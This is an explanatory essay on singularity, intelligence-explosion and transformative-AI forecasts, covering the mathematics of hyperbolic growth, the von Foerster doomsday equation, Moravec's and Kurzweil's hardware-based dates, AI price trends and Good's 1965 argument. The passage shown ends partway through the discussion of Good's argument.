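# Singularity forecasts and the evidence on AI's social effects

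## What singularity, intelligence explosion and transformative AI mean

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence makes technological change too fast or too strange for people to follow or foresee. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1950s and have often predicted when it would happen. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the world was already in it. People use the word for several different predictions, some of which contradict each other, so whether his claim is true depends on the definition.

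The predictions also differ in subject. Some are capability forecasts, which are about what AI systems will be able to do and when, and others are social-effect forecasts, which are about how AI will affect jobs, incomes, health, politics or daily life. Evidence for a capability forecast is often poor evidence for a social-effect forecast, because a lot has to happen after an AI system gains a skill before anyone's life changes.

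### Three meanings of "singularity"

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of "singularity" and finds three main groups: accelerating change, a prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had identified much the same three schools in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a nonprofit that studies advanced AI. He attributed a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim to each school, and most of the problems come from the strong claims.

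Accelerating change is the view that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change in the next few decades. In its strong form, progress follows smooth curves that forecasters can use to predict roughly when a given technology will arrive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate. This sense of "singularity" does not require superhuman machines. The mathematician John von Neumann, who spoke in the 1950s of an approaching "singularity" in human history, seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind.

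That reading of von Neumann comes from Vinge (1993), *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the essay that did most to spread the prediction-horizon sense of "singularity". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, noticed that authors who tried to extrapolate technology carefully kept running into "an opaque wall across the future". Once a story contained minds greater than human, its author could no longer work out what happened next. The strong claim is that nobody can predict anything beyond that point. Its supporters argue by analogy that to predict where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move, you would have to play chess as well as it did. But the analogy doesn't fully support the claim, because someone who cannot predict any of Deep Blue's moves can still safely predict that it will beat him.

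An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by AI systems building better AI systems. The statistician I. J. Good described it in 1965. In Yudkowsky's strong version, which he compares to a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If 100 improvements lead to only 90 more, and those to 81, the process dies out after about 1,000 in total, but if 100 lead to 110, and those to 121, it keeps growing until it meets a physical limit.

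The core claims support one another, but as Yudkowsky pointed out, the strong claims do not. For example, someone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that the world after that arrival is predictable and that progress will keep its old pace even when much faster minds are doing the work.

So a person can consistently hold one of these views and reject the others. Imagine a chip engineer who has tracked the price of computing for thirty years, expects it to keep falling by the same percentage each year, and concludes that life in 2050 will be very different. She accepts accelerating change but rejects the horizon, because she trusts her curve enough to publish numbers for 2050. She also rejects the explosion, because in her experience every generation of chips takes more engineering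 effort than the last, and she expects the extra difficulty to use up the extra ability of AI designers. Altman's position seems close to hers, since he described one continuing exponential curve with no decisive tipping point.

### Transformative AI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Partly to get away from the word "singularity", researchers have adopted terms with tighter definitions. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society would rival that of the Industrial Revolution. The term comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where Holden Karnofsky gave it two definitions in 2016. In the rough one, transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The detailed one requires at least one of the following:

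- AI able to do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition
- AI able to do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or over half of all wages, at about the cost of employing people
- an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition

This is a very high bar, and people often underestimate it. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser complained that readers confused the term with the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and they changed much more after the Industrial Revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

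The two definitions also mix forecasts of effects with forecasts of ability. The rough definition is about effects, so if society does not change, the AI was not transformative, however clever it was. The jobs criterion in the detailed definition is about ability. Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other, and that AI systems able to do something unaided might not end up doing it that way. A prediction of "transformative AI by 2040" can therefore mean different things depending on which definition the forecaster has in mind.

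Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. This definition, which concerns only ability, is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's and to the one in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a model for forecasting AI progress.

Recursive self-improvement is the feedback loop in which AI helps make the next, more capable AI. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) treats this loop as the mechanism, an intelligence explosion as the process it may set off, and a singularity as the supposed end state. It also distinguishes weak self-improvement, in which a system improves its results within a fixed method and the gains shrink, from strong self-improvement, in which the system gets better at making improvements. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes three feedback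 loops, in which AI improves AI software, improves chip designs, or expands chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, and the production loop has the longest because it needs new factories.

Any of these could happen without the others. AI could be transformative without being superintelligent if it excelled at a few important things. Open Philanthropy gives the example of systems that speed up science enormously by reading the literature, generating hypotheses and designing experiments, but lack many ordinary human abilities.

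Superintelligence does not require a self-improvement loop either, because human engineers might build it themselves. Sandberg describes a simple model in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises at a steady rate from a low start. Although their progress never accelerates, the machines seem to make none for years, then cross the narrow range between a dull human and a brilliant one and keep improving. Superintelligence might also not be transformative, at least for a while, if its owners or a government kept it locked up.

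Finally, self-improvement could run into limits. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story about the arrival of superhuman AI, gives an illustration. Suppose the cost of training a model of a given quality has been halving every year, and AI then makes research 100 times faster. The cost now halves every 3.65 days. But if only five to ten more halvings are possible, progress stops after 18 to 37 days. The feedback loop would be real, but the limits might lie well short of superintelligence.

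### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The mathematical arguments depend on the distinction between exponential and hyperbolic growth, which people blur by calling almost any fast growth "exponential". A quantity growing exponentially grows by the same percentage in each period. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises so fast that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

One equation in Sandberg's review covers both cases:

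X′ = g·X^φ

Here X is a stock, such as knowledge, X′ is the speed at which it grows, g is a constant, and φ (phi) measures how strongly the existing stock helps to produce more. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential. If φ is less than 1, the percentage growth rate falls over time. If φ is greater than 1, X becomes infinite at a finite date. The table compares φ = 1 with φ = 2, with X starting at 100 and initially growing at 10% a year in both cases.

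| Year | Exponential (φ = 1) | Hyperbolic (φ = 2) | Hyperbolic growth rate at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 10% a year |
| 5 | 165 | 200 | 20% a year |
| 8 | 223 | 500 | 50% a year |
| 9 | 246 | 1,000 | 100% a year |
| 9.9 | 269 | 10,000 | 1,000% a year |
| 10 | 272 | no finite value | no finite value |

The exponential quantity doubles about every seven years, so it gets very large but is finite on any date. The hyperbolic quantity takes 5 years to double, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on. Those intervals add up to 10 years and include infinitely many doublings, so the quantity grows without limit as year 10 approaches. That date is very sensitive to φ. With the same 10% initial growth rate and φ = 1.1, it moves from year 10 to year 100.

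Human population followed a hyperbolic curve for a long time. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted one to about two thousand years of data in 1960 and found that, on that curve, population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, explains the underlying idea that people, unlike bacteria in a dish, can think as well as multiply. The economist Michael Kremer later built this idea into a model in which more people produce more inventions, inventions let the land feed more people, and population rises until everyone is back at subsistence. The growth rate of population is then proportional to population, which is the φ = 2 case in the table.

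The date has now passed. About 8.3 billion people are alive, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). Growth had already fallen below the curve in the 1970s. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, notes that von Foerster's paper was tongue-in-cheek and that its discussion anticipated social, biological or ecological limits.

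Some economists rule out φ greater than 1 because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg thinks this goes too far, and he seems to be right. A hyperbolic curve can describe real growth well for a long period, even though growth must depart from it before the date at which the curve reaches infinity. Hardly anyone who predicts a singularity expects literal infinity, so the fact that infinity is physically impossible does not refute them. But a good fit to past data does not show that growth will continue. A logistic curve, which flattens out towards a ceiling, looks almost exactly like an exponential in its early stages. Sandberg takes explosive growth from AI seriously because people could copy artificial minds, which would restore the old link between more output and more inventors.

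### Forecasts, medians, modes and scenarios

A proper forecast gives a probability that a stated event will happen by a stated date. Vinge's remark that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030 has an event and dates but no probability, so it is hard to score. By contrast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, gave a probability. In November 2026, it put the chance that AI able to beat top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028 at 35 to 65%. It also predicted that a superhuman AI researcher, roughly an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI, would probably arrive in 2027 if there was no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments imposed such a slowdown and no superhuman AI researcher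 arrived in 2027, the forecast would not have failed.

Forecasters often boil their probabilities down to a single date, and there are two common ways of doing it. The median is the date a forecaster thinks as likely to be beaten as missed. The mode is the single most likely date. They can be years apart. Here is an invented forecast:

| Arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
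| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 12% | 47% |
| 2030 | 8% | 55% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 75% |
| Later or never | 25% | 100% |

The modal year is 2027, since no other single year has a higher probability. The median falls in 2030, when the running total passes 50%. This forecaster could truthfully say "2027 is the most likely year" while believing that there is an 80% chance of it not happening in 2027. (Someone who thinks the event will probably never happen has no median date at all, but can still have a mode.)

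When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, 2027 was its authors' modal year, but their median years for artificial general intelligence were later, 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and 2031 for Eli Lifland. By January 2026, these medians had moved to December 2030 and January 2035. Several newspapers compared the old mode with the new medians, which made the change look larger than it was. The AI Futures Project corrected them in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, but conceded that it had not reported its old medians very prominently.

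A scenario is one detailed story about how events might unfold. *AI 2027*, for example, presents its story as one of many possible futures. Detail makes a scenario vivid and easier to check, but also less likely to come true as a whole. If a story has ten steps, each with an independent 80% chance, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. It would therefore be unfair to call a scenario a failed forecast because one detail turned out wrong, and a mistake to think the whole story is probable because each step is plausible.

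### From capability to social effect

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes the time until someone develops an AI with a certain ability from the time until that AI has some impact in the physical world. Diffusion, the spread of a technology into use by people and organisations, comes between the two. A capability may not spread as expected, and if it does, it may still not have the expected social effect.

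Suppose a company builds a system that finds tumours on medical scans as accurately as a specialist. A test on a few thousand scans can establish this capability. Before the system can affect patients, regulators have to approve it, hospitals have to buy it and connect it to their software, insurers have to decide whether to pay, and somebody has to accept liability for the tumours it misses. This may take years, and some hospitals may never adopt the system.

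Even then the effect on staffing is unclear. Say that radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, spend 40% of their time reading images and the rest on procedures, patients and colleagues. If the system halves the reading time, each scan needs 20% less of a radiologist's time. With the same number of scans, a hospital could manage with a fifth fewer radiologists. But if quicker reading leads doctors to order 25% more scans, the total workload is back where it started and the hospital needs exactly as many as before. If they order 50% more, it has to hire. All three outcomes are compatible with the same machine and the same test score, so even a perfect capability forecast would not have told the hospital how many people to train. (What actually happened to radiologists is a separate story.)

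*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) observes that anyone with enough money could already carry out widespread surveillance. Whether such surveillance permanently changed authoritarian governments' ability to suppress dissent depended more on politics than on technology.

Expecting very capable AI soon is also different from technological optimism, the view that technology will, on balance, make human life much better. Many people expect such AI soon and fear it. Lifland and colleagues followed their 2027 forecast with a call for an industry-wide pause, and Vinge, who mentioned his own "rampant technological optimism", counted human extinction among the possible results.

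## Singularity predictions since 1958 and the reasoning behind their dates

The first recorded mention of a technological singularity dates from 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". The passage, which Vinge quotes, gives no date for the singularity and no calculation. The first dates came over the next few years from people who were trying to build thinking machines, or hoped to, and were little more than hunches. Later forecasters calculated their dates, some by estimating when computers would match the processing power of the brain and others by fitting a curve to a long stretch of history and extending it.

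### Early guesses and later calculations

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said in a 1957 talk that machines could already think, learn and create, and that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 he went further, predicting that machines would be able to do any human work by 1980. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original texts of many early predictions for Open Philanthropy, thinks this forecast is less extreme than it looks, because Simon added that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with others face to face. Simon was predicting what machines could do, and he still expected people to keep many jobs.

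Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected machines to overtake people within his lifetime. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted him as predicting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years", but the quote is unreliable. Minsky denied saying it, and the journalist also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor as fit to roam the Moon.

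I. J. Good changed his predicted date several times. In 1959 he guessed 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he said 1978, at a cost of about $500 million. In 1965 he said only that the machine would probably arrive before the century ended, and in 1970 he said about 1994, give or take ten years. He based his 1962 reasoning on cost. Evolution took billions of years to produce a baby, but only the last million of them in human form, so he thought the hard part was probably to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A baby would then cost many times more, and a baby Newton only a few per cent more than that. This argument doesn't lead to the year 1978, which Good admitted was a guess.

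Muehlhauser found that many early researchers were hopeful because they thought chess contained the essence of intelligence and that working out how people think would take only a few years. By 1977 John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI project, was saying it might take five to 500 years. He thought the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first.

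Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil, by contrast, tied their dates to trends. The roboticist Moravec mainly forecast hardware in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Vinge forecast superhuman intelligence. Kurzweil forecast something broader, a period of very rapid and deep change, according to the definition Williams quotes in *The Singularity Is Near by Ray Kurzweil*.

| Forecaster | Wording | Date | Source of the date |
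|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1960 | Machines capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Judgement |
| Minsky, 1961 | "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence" | None (Minsky died in 2016) | Judgement |
| Minsky, 1967 | "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved" | Within a generation | Judgement |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine is "more probable than not" | By the end of 2000 | Judgement |
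| Moravec, 1988 | In summary: computers will have enough power for human-level AI | 2010 for a supercomputer, 2020 to 2030 for a $10,000 machine | Hardware curve and brain estimate |
| Vinge, 1993 | "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030" | 2005 to 2030 | Hardware trend, without a calculation |
| Moravec, 1998 | "the required hardware will be available in cheap machines in the 2020s" | 2020s | Hardware curve and brain estimate |
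| Kurzweil, 2005 and 2024 | "the pace of technological change will be so rapid, its impact so deep" | 2029 for human-level AI, 2045 for the singularity | Hardware curve, brain estimate and long-run history |

These dates refer to different events, so averaging them or calling one forecaster bolder than another makes little sense. Moravec could be right about hardware in the 2020s even if nobody could write the software. Vinge's predicted range runs through 2030.

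### Matching computers to the brain

The hardware method uses an estimate of how much computing the brain does and a curve showing how much computing a fixed sum of money buys over time. The forecast date is when the curve reaches the estimate.

Moravec started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it well and robot-vision programs do something similar. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, about ten times a second, and a computer needs around 100 instructions to make one such detection. That gives:

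100 instructions × 1 million detections × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions a second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec concluded that matching it would take 100 trillion instructions a second.

The scaling step is the weakest, because it assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) explains that in the 1980s he scaled by the number of neurons and got 10 trillion, then switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger. With the round figures in his 1998 article (100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain), counting neurons would give only one trillion. Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue played about as well as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with the equivalent of one-thirtieth of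 Moravec's estimate for the brain, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply one-thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and one-third or one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so this isn't much of a check.

Errors like these matter less than one might expect. If the computing that a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, an estimate of the brain that is ten times too low makes the date only five years too early. The assumed pace of progress matters more. In the late 1990s, Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, noted that a $1,600 laptop could carry out more than 500 million instructions a second, so $1,000 bought roughly 300 million. Reaching 100 trillion from there takes about 18 doublings. Counting from 1999, the date would be:

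- 2017 if computing power doubled every 12 months, the pace Moravec saw in the late 1990s
- 2026 if it doubled every 18 months, as in the 1980s
- 2036 if it doubled every two years, as in the decades after the Second World War

His answer, the 2020s, falls in the middle.

Some estimates of the brain's computing power differ by much more than a factor of ten, though. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop at which most participants accepted Moravec's view that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people assume, which could have left the computers of the day ten billion times too weak. Closing that gap would take 33 doublings, or about 50 years at 18 months each.

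Moravec's dates changed over time, partly because he changed what he was forecasting. In 1974 he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could link a million cheap processors and match the brain in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s no such programme was expected, so he allowed 20 years for a supercomputer to match it, if people worked on it as hard as the weapons laboratories did. Later he stopped assuming a large project and forecast when an ordinary buyer could afford such a machine. Over the same period his estimate of the brain's computing power rose from one trillion operations a second to ten trillion, then to 100 trillion. The date for cheap machines barely changed, because computing costs had started falling faster.

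This reasoning covers only hardware, and a computer as powerful as a brain does nothing without software. McCarthy, who was Moravec's adviser, thought that existing computers were already powerful enough and that only theory was missing. Moravec replied by citing the history of computer vision. Programs running at one million instructions a second could follow a white line, at 100 million they could follow a road, and at a billion they could build a coarse three-dimensional picture of their surroundings. AI researchers' computers had been stuck at about one million instructions a second for decades, which in his view explained much of the field's slow progress. This is decent evidence that weak hardware held vision back, but it doesn't show that powerful hardware is enough for everything else a mind does.

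Vinge relied on the same trend but was more cautious about software. He expected programmers to make many false starts, so machines would probably "wake up" only when their hardware was well beyond the brain's. He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. He also described what would happen if his prediction failed, which is unusual in this literature. In that case, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. People would have some very powerful computers, but nothing would ever wake up.

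### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the claim that each generation of technology provides better tools for making the next, so capability per dollar grows exponentially and the growth rate itself slowly rises. He accepts that any one technology reaches its limits, but argues that another then takes over, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes and integrated circuits from separate transistors. Moravec's chart also shows accelerating growth, with computing per dollar rising about a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940 and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, and doubling faster still after that.

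In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 10^16 calculations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure, and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by around 2020. He allowed most of another decade for the software, which gave him a date of 2029.

Kurzweil's later date, 2045, depends on a larger amount of computing power. On his curve, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations a second by the mid-2040s, as much as ten billion human brains. A trillion dollars a year would buy a billion such machines. Each year's machines would have about a billion times the computing power of all the people alive in 2005, and Kurzweil chose that as the threshold for the singularity. A billionfold increase takes 30 doublings, so the choice of threshold affects the 2045 date far more than any likely error in the estimate of the brain's computing power. He could have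 defended a threshold equal to the computing power of all those people, or a thousand times it, equally well. He kept both dates in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

Kurzweil also argued from a much longer history. He listed milestones from the origin of life to the computer and plotted the time from each one to the next against how long ago it happened, on logarithmic scales. The points fall roughly on a straight line, with the time between milestones shrinking towards zero near the present. If that pattern continues, milestones should soon come every year, then every week.

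### The doomsday equation, worked through

The most thoroughly tested example of fitting a curve to history is von Foerster's 1960 population equation. Demographers start from a simple rule:

growth in population = a × N

Here N is the number of people and a is births minus deaths per person each year. If a is constant, growth is exponential. Biologists usually assume that a falls as a population gets crowded, which produces an S-shaped curve and works well for fruit flies in milk bottles. Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed the opposite for people. Because people communicate and cooperate, a larger population copes better with nature, so a rises with N. With a proportional to a power of N, the solution is a hyperbola:

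N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

They fitted the three constants to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and got:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The .87 of a year falls on 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. The exact day was part of the joke, since the margin of error on t₀ was five and a half years either way. With an exponent so close to 1, the population at any point doubles in about half the time remaining until t₀.

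At the start of 2026, t₀ − t is 0.87. Raised to the power 0.99 it is about 0.871, and dividing 1.79 × 10^11 by that gives 205 billion people, about 25 times the real figure. Here is how the curve compares with United Nations estimates at other dates:

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
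| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

The equation predicted total population very well for more than thirty years after publication. In 1987 the systems scientist Umpleby published an article in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to doomsday. Growth had slowed in the 1970s, but the population had built up a lead that took about two decades to lose. The total therefore still made the forecast look accurate after it had failed.

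The curve also fit the past well, with a typical error of about 7% over two thousand years that included several technological revolutions. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that, with the evidence available in their own times, Charlemagne would have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But when they ran the curve backwards to find the first human being, they got a date about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

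The date was also less certain than the stated margin suggests. *End of the world in 2026?*, an online explainer that lets readers adjust the constants, notes that a doomsday around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also fits reasonably well. A change in a hyperbola's exponent can offset a change in its final date, so two curves that look much the same over the past can reach infinity decades apart.

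### Why population sped up and then slowed down

Von Foerster and his colleagues offered only cooperation as the reason for this acceleration. Kremer's 1993 model of people, inventions and food gives a firmer explanation, which a simplified version can illustrate. Suppose food output on a fixed amount of land equals A × √N, where A is the level of technology and N is the population. The square root is there because extra workers on the same fields add less and less. Food per person is then A/√N. If population always grows until food per person is back at subsistence, N must be proportional to A², so a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 2% more people. Now suppose everyone has the same small chance of inventing something that everyone else can copy. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to N, and so is the growth rate of population.

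Kremer tested whether more people produce more inventions by comparing regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If they do, the larger regions should have pulled ahead, and by about 1500 they had. The Old World had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. With so few cases, other explanations are possible, such as differences in crops and animals. Still, no one could have derived this prediction from a curve drawn through world totals.

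In the model, hyperbolic growth depends on better technology increasing the population, and that link broke in the twentieth century. Technology kept improving and food output kept up, but birth rates fell as people became richer, better educated and more likely to see their children survive. Better technology now raised incomes instead of the number of people. A still grows at a rate proportional to the population, but the population no longer rises with A. If the population is steady, hyperbolic growth becomes exponential. *End of the world in 2026?* attributes the failure to the equation's lack of a resource limit. That seems wrong, since birth rates fell furthest in rich, well-fed countries.

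Von Foerster and his colleagues wrote that people would need to cut births to about half the 1960 rate, or a little over two children per family, and they expected this to be extraordinarily difficult. When demographers objected to the equation, von Foerster's group replied in 1962 with an article on "projections" versus "forecasts". A projection gives the result if a trend continues, while a forecast also claims that the trend will continue.

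Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that this slowdown cancelled a singularity that had been approaching for thousands of years. Like Sandberg, he thinks AI might bring it back by letting people turn money into researchers. Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, in which machines do the AI research, also reaches infinity at a finite date. Whether AI brings the singularity back depends on how productive artificial researchers are, which cannot be determined from population data.

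### Objections to fitted curves

Kurzweil's milestone chart, unlike the population data, depends on someone's judgment of what counts as a milestone. Historians know far more about recent centuries than about remote ages, so they list more events from them. If a writer picks one event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million, one from ten million, and so on down to ten years ago, the gaps between events are 900 million years, 90 million, 9 million and so on. On Kurzweil's axes these gaps form a perfect straight line, whatever the events were. A scholar who used the same method in 1500 would have found history converging on 1500. Kurzweil answered critics by combining 15 lists from different sources. This rules out the possibility that he picked events to suit himself, but all 15 lists date from modern times and could share the same bias.

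Growth that looks exponential may be the early part of an S-shaped, or logistic, curve. When a logistic curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, it is only 10% below the matching exponential. That gap is hard to see in data that scatter by 7%, as the population estimates did. Yet the exponential would hit the ceiling after only a little more than three further doublings. In 2002, the physicist Theodore Modis fitted both kinds of curve to thirteen sets of historical milestones, preferred the logistic, and concluded that the pace of change was already near its maximum and would soon decline. Modis and Kurzweil reached opposite conclusions from much the same kind of evidence, mostly because they started with different curves.

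Kurzweil's answer is that a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off. This is reasonable for computing, where it has happened several times, but weaker as a law. A chain of S-curves keeps rising only if each new curve starts in time, and past data don't guarantee that the next one will.

The economist Quiggin (2005), in *Singularity draft review (crossposted at CT)*, objected that fast progress in computing is little evidence of fast progress in the rest of life. His review copy of Kurzweil's book took six weeks to reach Australia from the United States, about as long as a steamship took in his great-grandfather's day. Americans were spending more time in their cars than a generation earlier, and he thought nothing in recent biotechnology compared with penicillin or the contraceptive pill. He thought only the argument from Moore's law was worth taking seriously, but he doubted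 that any exponential trend could continue indefinitely. Moore's law would require transistors smaller than atoms within 15 years, and the industry's plans covered perhaps another hundredfold increase in computing power.

Quiggin wrote that chip speed was still doubling, but one of his readers pointed out that clock speeds had stalled at around four gigahertz because faster chips overheated. Only transistor density was still on trend. The correction helps Quiggin's case. A forecaster in 2000 could have extended either curve and called it Moore's law, but the clock-speed forecast would have been badly wrong within five years, while the density forecast would have held up.

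In October, Quiggin reissued the review in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), with a subtitle that puts superhuman AI 20 years away, "like fusion power". Most of the forecasters in the table above named years and stuck to them, so the comparison is unfair to them, though it fits Good quite well. Quiggin reposted the review again a month later in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026). By then he found it slightly more plausible that AI would radically transform some fields, including coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unchanged than that it would take over the economy. He argues that the outcome depends on how strongly demand for computing responds to lower prices.

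### Trends that held

People who predicted the end of these trends have a poor record as well. Moravec recalls that in the mid-1970s, when the smallest details on a chip were about three micrometres across, experienced engineers wrote many articles warning that progress was nearly over. Research laboratories already had solutions, and the industry adopted them once it needed them. Similar warnings appeared in 1996. In *The Singularity Is Near*, a review of Kurzweil's book, the investor and blogger Peter (2005) thought Kurzweil had made a good case that extending trends such as Moore's law works better than most other ways of forecasting. This modest claim is probably correct, because the alternatives include expert hunches like Simon's and Good's, which are not hard to improve on.

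The cost of computing kept falling. Honigmann, reviewing Kurzweil's 2024 book in the *Spectator*, reports that a dollar bought about 12 million computations a second in 2005 and about 48 billion two decades later. That is a 4,000-fold improvement, or one doubling every 19 or 20 months, compared with the hundredfold that industry plans seemed to allow when Quiggin wrote. The levelling-off that Vinge had described as the sign of a failed singularity did not appear. At the newer price, $1,000 buys 48 trillion computations a second, about half of Moravec's figure for the brain. If we make the generous assumption that one of Kurzweil's computations equals one of Moravec's instructions, Moravec's forecast of cheap brain-scale hardware in the 2020s was close. This does not show how accurate these forecasters were about AI itself.

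The price of using AI has fallen faster still. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games such as chess. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science for an average of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times cheaper.

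Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics but 7- to 10-fold for games. The rate also slows with the time since a model first reached a given score, from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. The main data also cover a short period, whereas Moravec had almost a century of data. Roodman (2026), in the full report, *The plunging price of thought*, dates the 13-fold rate from 2023, and only coarser evidence extends it back to 2021.

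There is also a dispute about what to measure, as there was with clock speed. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built price indices from more than 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models. Tracking the same model from month to month, as statistical agencies do for software, Zhu found that prices fell by about 10% a year over 2025 and 2026. After an adjustment for model quality, they fell by about half each year. That is still much slower than a 13-fold annual fall, which would be 92%, partly because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while Zhu follows prices across the market. Zhu's quality adjustment is also sensitive to the choice of tests. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it moved the index by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a total fall of 0.73.

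Zhu found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because newer reasoning models produce much more text to reach an answer. This is compatible with Epoch's result if customers keep moving to newer models and spend their savings on longer reasoning. A forecaster who extends the 13-fold trend can reasonably say that today's AI abilities will soon cost almost nothing. But the forecaster can't use the trend to predict when models will gain new abilities, because the price curve for a given score begins only when a model first reaches that score.

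## The argument that machines would design better machines

An argument from the 1960s gives a reason to expect new abilities to arrive faster and faster, without relying on price curves, hardware trends or estimates of the brain's computing power. Designing machines takes intelligence, so a machine more intelligent than its designers should be able to design a better machine than they can, and that machine could design a better one still. The difficulty is estimating how large each improvement would be and how long it would take.

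### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only two sentences to state it. As numbered steps, it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
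4. If people build one, an "intelligence explosion" will follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 4 doesn't follow from steps 1 to 3, although Good thought it "unquestionably" did. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is a better designer than they are, then it can improve on itself at least once. But steps 1 to 3 don't determine how large that improvement or the next one would be. All three could be true if the second machine were 1% better than the first and the third were 0.1% better than the second.

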